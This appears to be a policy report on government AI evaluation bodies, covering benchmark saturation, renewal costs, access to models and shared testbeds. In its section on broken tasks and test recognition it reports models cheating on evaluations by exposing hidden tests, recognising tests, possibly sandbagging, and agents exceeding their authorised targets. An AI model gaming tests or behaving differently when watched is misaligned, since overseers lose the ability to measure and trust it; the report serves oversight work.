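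Mathematics tests have worn out just as fast. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected edition, and the set's owners declared it saturated. UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network remains slightly more useful. A model first completed it in April 2026, so it no longer shows the upper limit of what the strongest models can do, but evaluators can still compare how often different models finish it.

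A weak set-up can hide saturation. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported that the model scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software adapted to it than with the benchmark's standard software. A testing body that used only the standard software would have thought the test could still measure large improvements.

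### Answers in the training data

Leaked questions inflate scores. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a quarter of all the questions. It will score about 55%, and evaluators will not be able to tell from the score which answers it remembered.

Models could always have seen the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, during training because the problems and their solutions come from public code. OpenAI found in a February 2026 audit that frontier models had seen some of them. A cybersecurity benchmark may have had the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra's score on it fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark's makers rebuilt it without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of that fall may have happened because flaws that people found years ago are probably easier to find than undiscovered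 ones.

Keeping test questions private makes them leak more slowly, but a tester still has to send each question to the computer running the model, which someone else usually owns. For its private tasks, METR uses open-source models only through hosting companies that keep none of the data. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. FrontierMath's owners kept most of its problems unpublished, and in June 2026 they had to address errors in 42% of them.

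### Mistakes that only strong models reveal

Faulty tasks are hard to spot while models are weak, because an impossible task looks the same as a difficult one. Suppose 5% of a test's tasks are broken. A model that can solve 40% of the sound tasks fails 62% of the whole test, and broken tasks make up only 8% of its failures. If a model can solve 99% of the sound tasks, broken tasks make up 84% of its failures.

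That is roughly what happened to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote correct code every time might therefore score only about 84%, and a model that scored much higher may have memorised the accepted solutions. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, and found a large share of faulty tasks there too.

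A broken task can also let a model succeed without doing the work. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with such attempts:

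| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the resulting figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on other scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. Those grounds are reasonable but much weaker than an independent measurement.

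### Models that recognise a test

METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. This matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task.

OpenAI built a new behaviour test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Evaluators give the model a difficult or impossible task and watch whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's score of zero could mean that it is better behaved or that it has learned to recognise such tests. The score also leaves no room to show that a later model is better still, so the test lost some of its usefulness within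 weeks.

Writing fresh tasks solves the problem of leaked tests, but a model can recognise a new task as a test just as easily if it has the same artificial style. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by including untidy files and plausible users, but this takes longer. METR adds that it may become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule this out.

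### How a replacement task is made

A test designer starts with a self-contained task, writes unambiguous instructions, and finds a way for software to check the result. The check is often the hardest part because it has to accept every correct solution, including ones the designer didn't think of, and reject every attempt to pass without solving the task.

METR then hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to try the task. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of four and nine hours give a length of six hours. This leaves out failed attempts, but if half the people who try a task give up, it is probably harder than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of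 METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

A finished suite still takes work each time evaluators use it. METR first adjusts its software on a small set of practice tasks, then launches six attempts at each task in the main set, about 1,000 attempts in total. These should take a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart some attempts. AI models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, staff look for more by hand, and several people review the suspected cases. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A testing body that gets a model three weeks before launch might have time to repair a few tasks, but not to design new ones.

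METR last fully renewed its task suite in January 2026, ten months after introducing it. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others, which raised the total from 170 to 228. METR had to remove or redefine 55 of the original tasks, about a third, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. The 73 new tasks came from an existing collection and had since passed METR's quality checks. Using them was quicker than inventing new ones, but a team can't repeat this once its stockpile runs out. In February 2026, METR's progress report described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

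Renewing a test also changes the scores it produces. When METR updated its tasks and software, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR remeasured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some were no longer publicly available. A body that wants to compare this year's models with last year's has to run the old models on the new tests while those models are still available.

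### What longer tests cost

Published cost figures are incomplete. GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, cost around $100,000, or a little over $200 a question. At a meeting in 2025, FrontierMath's owners offered mathematicians $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem that a then-current OpenAI model couldn't solve. If all 50 original problems had cost that much, the prizes alone would have come to $375,000 for a test that lasted 14 months.

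Human trials get expensive as tasks get longer. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, METR paid its experts about $1,855 on average for an eight-hour attempt, or $232 an hour. The table applies that rate to ten new tasks of each length, with three attempts per task. It assumes that the best model starts with a horizon of 16 hours and that horizons double every 131 days.

| Length of new tasks | Cost of human trials | Time until models' horizon reaches this length |
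|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | $223,000 | 4 months |
| 64 hours | $445,000 | 9 months |
| 128 hours | $891,000 | 13 months |
| 256 hours | $1.8 million | 17 months |

Each doubling of the cost adds just over four months. Trials at all four lengths would cost about $3.3 million, a third of the American centre's $10 million appropriation, not including the cost of writing the tasks. They would also be slow, since one attempt at a 256-hour task takes more than six working weeks.

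Asking experts how long a task would take is much cheaper than timing people doing it. METR used expert estimates or something similar for most of its long tasks, and had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that last eight hours or more. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 16 hours could then mean 7 hours or 37. Rough estimates may therefore be fine for tracking the speed of progress, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

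METR has partly changed the kind of test it uses. In September 2026 it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks over ten business days of access. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Such a contest has no fixed top score, so it should wear out more slowly than a pass-or-fail task. Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a broader update, with 11 named contributors. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as rating philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks are harder to saturate, but people have to do more of the scoring, and they may disagree.

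AI models can't yet do much of the work of designing new tests. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, although they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The Russian site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluation. This obstacle may not last long, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows agents improving quickly on research tasks in general.

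### Can a test run for many years?

Tests that measure how capable the best models are wear out quickly. METR's suite needed a major update after ten months, and FrontierMath Tier 4 had worn out after 14. The Institute for Progress expects a centre to save on engineers because tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", but this is clearly wrong for tests of this kind.

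The institute, however, expects government to do little of that kind of testing, because industry already does it well. It is more interested in national security tests, some of which should last longer. Suppose a test measures whether a model can guide a beginner through a particular step in making a weapon. The step stays dangerous however good models become, so the test doesn't need to rank the strongest ones. Once every frontier model passes, though, evaluators learn nothing more from running it on them and have to test their safeguards instead, against methods of attack that keep changing. The old test would still be useful for smaller models that anyone can download, as long as its owner kept the answers private and repaired any faults.

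Tests also stay useful longer for foreign and open models that trail the frontier, but only by the length of the gap. If those models are a year behind, a suite that frontier models outgrow in 14 months will last 26 months for them. Tests for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, may not last that long, because anyone who plants a backdoor can study the known tests and design around them. The institute calls this an open research problem.

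The software that runs the tests is a better long-term investment than the tests themselves. When METR moved from its own system to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, only three tasks in the comparison showed a statistically significant change in success rates. Simulated networks can also last, because engineers can make an attack harder by adding machines or active defenders without rebuilding the network.

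### How much of the work is renewal

The institute's budget for an equipped centre, with $24.6 million a year for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring and running tests, allows a rough estimate. Assume that the first full set of tests costs one year of the development budget, that replacements cost the same, and that running costs don't change. The yearly cost of renewal is then $24.6 million divided by the average life of a test:

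| Life of the tests | Renewal per year | Renewal as share of renewal and running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $2.5 million | 15% |
| 5 years | $4.9 million | 26% |
| Half last 5 years, half 18 months | $10.7 million | 44% |
| 18 months | $16.4 million | 54% |
| 1 year | $24.6 million | 64% |

The mixed case seems closest to what a government centre would face, with weapons thresholds in the long-lived half and measures of frontier ability in the short-lived half. Eighteen months may be too long an estimate for the short-lived half. If redefining a task takes a quarter of the work of adding one, METR's January update amounted to replacing its suite every 2.3 years, which was too slow to prevent saturation.

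Renewal's share would fall to about a third if a third of the development budget went on standards, which don't wear out in the same way. It would rise to 58% if the short-lived tests cost twice as much to replace as to build, which is plausible when each generation has to be longer than the last. A centre that tests frontier models should therefore probably expect to spend between a third and three-fifths of its testing effort on renewal. One that checks only fixed thresholds or trailing models might need only a quarter. In the mixed case, renewal alone would cost slightly more than the American centre's entire 2026 appropriation. The engineers who built the first tests would also have to stay to build the next ones.

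## Access to models and freedom to report findings

A testing body with experienced staff, a full budget and fresh tests still cannot evaluate a model that the developer withholds. It can also lose much of its value if its superiors stop it from publishing or make decisions without it. The British and American bodies ran into these problems in 2026, although both kept their funding.

### What the voluntary agreements grant

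Neither government has a general legal power to demand an unreleased model, so both depend on agreements with developers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American agreements of 2024 allowed testing before and after release but did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, Edwards reported. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section about these agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

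UK AISI has similar arrangements, which worked very well for a time. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's first Mythos model for testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

A developer can refuse to provide access to its models without breaking any law. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported in 2024 that a parliamentary committee had found the UK AI Safety Institute unable to get some developers' models, despite what companies had agreed at the November 2023 AI summit. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned a system in which testers see only what companies agree to show them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

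Evaluators can also lose access before they finish testing. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. UK AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). GPT-5.5 would still appear on a list of models the institute had tested, even though nobody in government had checked the safeguards in the version released to the public.

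Outsiders can't easily tell when an evaluator has lost access to models. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given UK AISI their latest models before release. The AI minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). When the institute lost access that autumn, the public learned of it from newspapers.

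### Britain loses early access and regains it

In August, Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the consequences of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. UK AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, although comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public reason. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute, but nobody confirmed this. OpenAI was still cooperating with UK AISI,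 which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy from within the White House. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried.

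The American government explained that it wanted to be sure American models were secure before foreign partners received them. A senior official added that the developers "are American companies" in substance and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The concern is reasonable, because evaluators often receive models with weakened safeguards, and each additional organisation that holds one gives spies another place to steal it from. But the British institute, which had to wait, had the better public record of finding faults in these models. An American review that runs first and alone is likely to miss some of what British testers would have found.

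The British government played down the effect, saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with both companies. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but officials who spoke privately to the Financial Times feared that Mythos 5.1 was the start of a trend.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine described this as a resumption of testing.

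The announcement is good evidence that British testers had a new Google model, but weaker evidence that everything had returned to normal. The reports about the American request named OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not list the other models or mention having Mythos 5.1. He was very confident that the institute could test the newest models. The Indian Express reported that he also said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

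The episode lasted about six weeks, from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's announcement. UK AISI's budget is £66 million a year, or about £7.6 million for six weeks. Most of that money was not wasted, because staff could work on older models, open models and research, but more spending during those weeks could not have secured an early test of Mythos 5.1.

A delay in access can be as bad as a refusal. Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before launch and American officials take 30 days to review it. British testers who have to wait for that review get 15 days. If the developer finishes the model 30 days before launch, they get none, even though nobody has formally denied them access. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time. Their institutes already have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, so they would not need a new treaty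 to do so.

### The halt to American reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security. The centre was to continue evaluating models for the government. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

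Testing bodies have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers choose a model or improve their own. This reason applies much more to methods and transcripts than to conclusions, and UK AISI's April report on Mythos shows that a testing body can publish its conclusions without its methods and transcripts.

It applies even less to some of the reports that CAISI had been publishing. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to ask that CAISI be free to continue its work and to publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed to CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These evaluations had warned American businesses about security flaws in models that anyone could download. He also argued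 that public findings help other researchers and test designers. Stopping those reports protected no American company's secrets and left businesses with less information about a product they might be using.

Secrecy hides mistakes in an assessment, as it does in private test questions, and a developer that disagrees with an unpublished assessment has nobody else to ask for a second opinion. Secrecy may also make it harder to recruit researchers, many of whom want to publish.

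Members of Congress also began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. By early November the centre had still not resumed publishing its research. In October Scale AI, rather than the centre, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark the two had built together, FedScoop reported. However, a benchmark does not replace the government's own judgement of a particular model.

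Britain's institute publishes more, though it has not been very accessible to Parliament. The chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to its director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). This matters much less than an order not to publish, but legislators need answers from a testing body whose work is partly secret.

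### An informal line to the White House

In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at the American centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics see this as political control and worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Others think the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps more money, by working closer to the president.

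In the optimistic reading, the argument about money is less plausible than the argument about prominence. Congress sets the centre's appropriation, and the administration had asked for a large increase months before anyone reported the new arrangement. But if the White House is going to decide which models people can use, evaluators who speak to its staff every week are more likely to be heard than those in a measurement agency.

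The fear of control is also well founded, but the halt to publication isn't the best evidence that the new reporting line is dangerous, because White House officials had stopped the reports five months before the line existed. The line could add pressure to change a finding before anyone writes it down. An evaluator who expects a hostile reception might describe a serious flaw as a moderate one, and no later reader would know. The centre could guard against this by having evaluators sign and date their conclusions, and send them to the developer, before any political official sees them, a rule that an informal arrangement probably lacks. Congress or an inspector general could then compare the original with whatever the White House received.

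### Who decided about Mythos and Fable

CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model just before the export controls of June 2026, but had little influence on them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended access for everyone, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

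The dispute was partly about a possible jailbreak. Testers can help settle such a dispute by finding out how reliably the method works, what it makes the model do, and whether other models would do the same without it. Yet none of the seven officials Politico listed as weighing in on the government's first response worked at CAISI. Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed for a deal to restore access.

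Two weeks after the directive, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. CAISI was again only peripherally involved.

Elected officials should arguably be the ones to decide on an export control, because it affects allies, customers and a large company's revenue, and technical staff have no mandate to weigh those things. But officials can still base the decision on a technical finding. Nobody outside the government knows whether they did in June, because CAISI had just lost permission to publish its findings.

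### What the June order secures

The main American response so far is the executive order Donald Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create compulsory licensing.

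An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is long enough to be useful to a prepared team, but too short to build a test for an unfamiliar danger.

The order does not restore CAISI's role. It requires the lead agencies to consult NIST but does not mention CAISI. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks. The framework reportedly excludes open models too, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmarks.

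Agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), but the administration did not publish it. Five Democratic senators asked on 3 August how agencies would classify models, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups from the left and right jointly asked for the framework's release in September.

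The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. The order gives several agencies a role in setting the standard, but the director makes the final decision, so most of the criticism stands. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres take no money from developers, but they would add time to a 30-day review unless they checked the benchmarks in advance rather than each result.

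It is unclear how voluntary the system is in practice. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this with the blocking of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which ended only after weeks of negotiation. A developer that has seen a competitor blocked will probably cooperate. That secures access for now, but a later administration could drop the pressure, and a developer under pressure may hand over only the minimum.

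### Four ways to secure access

The order is one of four arrangements that governments have adopted or proposed:

| Measure | Must developers give access? | When testing happens | Who tests | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA and other agencies | In force |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No | As developers agree | CAISSI | Through House committee |
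| American AI Security Act | Yes | 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more | NSA | Introduced 10 November |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on request | Mainly after the model goes on sale | EU AI Office or its appointed experts | Enforceable since August |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing tasks into law and authorise more money for it. An administration could then not abolish the centre by memo, and job candidates would have more reason to expect it to last. Transformer reports that the bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST and giving it more authority. But the bill would have prevented few of the setbacks of 2026. Developers could still refuse to supply a model, and officials could still ignore the evaluation results.

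Neither Transformer's account of this bill nor MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act mentions a duty to publish. Congress could easily add a clause requiring an unclassified summary within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with dangerous details in a classified annex. Such a clause would have kept CAISI's reports coming out without exposing its methods.

### Compulsory review and the shortage of testers

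Unlike the June order, the American AI Security Act would secure both access to models and influence over developers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. They would also have to supply information about its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would test whether the model has serious hacking ability or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

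Critics of compulsory review argue that it only delays releases if there aren't enough testers. The objection is strong, because passing a law does not create experienced testers. The NSA would also have to hire from the same small group of cleared specialists as CAISSI. Gottheimer himself says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers.

The bill addresses the objection by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. Suppose the NSA has two teams, each review occupies a team for 30 days, and developers submit 40 new or substantially changed models a year. The teams can finish about 24 of the 40 reviews.

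| Rule | Reviews finished in the first year | Models released without a finished review | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release until the review is finished | 24 | 0 | About 9 months by the end of the year, and growing |
| Release allowed after 30 days | 24 | 16 | 30 days |
| Release allowed after 60 days, with every review extended | 12 | 28 | 60 days |
| Four teams, release allowed after 30 days | 40 | 0 | 30 days |

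The deadline solves the problem of delay but not the shortage of testers. The public, rather than the developers, bears the consequences of that shortage, because 16 models a year reach users without a finished review. Extending a review helps when the NSA is waiting for a developer to answer questions, but not when it is waiting for its own staff. If the teams were already busy, extensions make the shortage worse.

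These figures also depend on submissions arriving evenly. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models on 22 September, and two teams could have reviewed only two of them. A developer that expected a difficult review could choose to submit in a crowded week.

I think the bill's rule is still better than an unlimited wait. A review system that delayed every new model for nine months would probably lose political support before it found much. But the rule makes the law depend on the NSA's budget, so a future government could weaken the law by cutting that budget, without amending the text. The agency should at least have to tell Congress how many deadlines it missed and for which models. It should also review the most capable models first and accept work that CAISI or UK AISI has already done.

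### Europe's power to demand a model

The EU is the only one of the three governments with a general power of this kind in force. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, or when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the model complies with the law. The European Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through its programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can go on to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

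A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which gives it a much stronger reason to cooperate than a memorandum does. But the power mainly covers models already on the European market. It doesn't guarantee the AI Office time to test a model before launch, so a dangerous model could be in use for weeks before an evaluation began.

The European Commission's new power to demand access to models may not help with a model that a developer keeps out of Europe. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. In September it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and nothing suggests that the Commission used its new power to get either model. If the Commission did demand a model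 that the US government had told the developer not to share, the developer would have to disobey one of them.

The AI Office would then need people to test whatever it received, and few of its staff could. Its legal power is stronger than UK AISI's, but UK AISI has much more practice using the access it gets.

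## Shared testbeds

A testbed is a facility or software environment in which evaluators run tests, such as a simulated company network or a locked room full of computers. Building one takes money and specialists, and most testing bodies are short of both, so they borrow testbeds from each other, from contractors and from larger government agencies. The savings can be large. If three institutes ran the human trials for long tasks once, split the cost and pooled the results, each would pay $1.1 million instead of the $3.3 million estimated earlier.

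Institutes can share software, test content, simulated environments or secure computers, on very different terms:

| What institutes share | Example | Who runs it | Who may use it | What sharing saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Inspect | UK AISI | Anyone | Writing code that connects models, tools and scoring |
| Test content | DualChem | Scale AI and CAISSI | Its makers, who hold the questions back | Experts' time to write and check questions |
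| Simulated environments | Cyber ranges | UK AISI, contractors such as Irregular | The owner's staff and clients | Engineers' time to build networks |
| Secure computing | Classified computers | US Energy Department laboratories | Cleared staff whose agency has an agreement | A new high-security building |

### Software and questions

UK AISI released Inspect, its open-source testing software, in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that gives the model each task and lets it use tools, and a scorer that checks the result. Because these parts are separate, an institute can run somebody else's tasks on a new model without rewriting them.

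A common format also makes results easier to compare. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three institutes tested the same two models in 2025, UK AISI proposed code to convert the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. The US did not take part, but the three institutes used a version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, that the US's CAISI had published.

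Test content is harder to share because a question loses its value once models have trained on it. Scale AI and the American centre made DualChem under a 2025 research agreement, in which the government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop reported that experts selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%, so the test can still be used to compare strong models. Models also tended to answer even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

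Scale AI keeps the questions private, so another country's institute would presumably need permission to run the test. Scale AI says it could build similar tests for any field the government cares about. That would probably be quicker than having a small government team write them, but much of the skill of writing tests would then stay at Scale AI.

### Simulated networks

Engineers have to fill a cyber range, or simulated network, with machines, accounts, plausible files and weaknesses, and restore it after each attempt. Few organisations can build many ranges, but variety matters because a model may do well on one network and badly on another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company uses outside partners partly because they offer more diverse environments than it could build alone.

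Contractors can spread the cost of a cyber range over several clients. Irregular, one of Anthropic's partners, has also run cyber tests for OpenAI. A government institute could hire the same firm and have a working range in weeks, but it would then rely on a supplier that is also paid by the companies whose models it tests.

### Computers that can hold a secret model

Most evaluators test a model by sending prompts to the developer's servers and reading the replies, which is enough to find out what the model will do in a given task. An evaluator who wants to examine the model's internal calculations needs its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

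Evaluators may also need a model's weights when the test questions are classified. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may contain classified design information that the government can't send to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to run where the questions are kept.

Hosting a model's weights creates a risk of theft because they are a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the copy without safeguards, and the developer could not recall it. Weapons data stored on the same computers would give a foreign intelligence service another reason to attack them.

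The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced processors for an evaluation cluster. Even 512 is only about 3% of the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. If one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes two terabytes of memory, half for the weights and half for work in progress, it needs 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. The smaller cluster could then run five copies at once and the larger one 20, which seems adequate for a few evaluations at a time.

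Protecting the cluster is much harder than buying it. The federation wants it to meet Security Level 5, the highest level in the research institute RAND's guide to protecting model weights, which requires resisting the most capable state attackers. The core would be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Staff would have to physically carry in models and software and check everything that left. Routine software repairs would take longer, and tests that needed the live internet could not run there.

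Nobody can buy a facility like this ready-made. The federation relies on work by Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, which found that neither existing data centres nor AI companies were secure enough. The government would first have to pay for new security research, and the proposal allows 12 to 18 months before construction begins. The target was full operation by early 2027, but the centre's $10 million appropriation could not have paid for that.

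The Energy Department's laboratories are the obvious temporary hosts because they already run classified computers, employ cleared staff and understand nuclear weapons data. According to a summary by the think tank IAPS, the proposal would use them at first for sensitive evaluations, and later for extra capacity and for top-secret work that the Commerce Department cannot originate itself. Borrowing time on an existing machine is far cheaper than building a new supercomputing facility for the Energy Department, which typically costs $400–600 million.

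But those machines have other users, and a testing centre with three weeks before a launch can't wait a month for weapons simulations to finish. If Gladstone AI is right that no existing data centre can keep out a determined state, an Energy Department laboratory may also be a risky place for a developer's most valuable weights, even if it is a good place for classified questions. The federation seems to accept this, since it wants a new building for the most sensitive work.

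CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow for classified testing, but the centre still needs a suitable room, computers and cleared staff. NIST's announcement did not name a facility.

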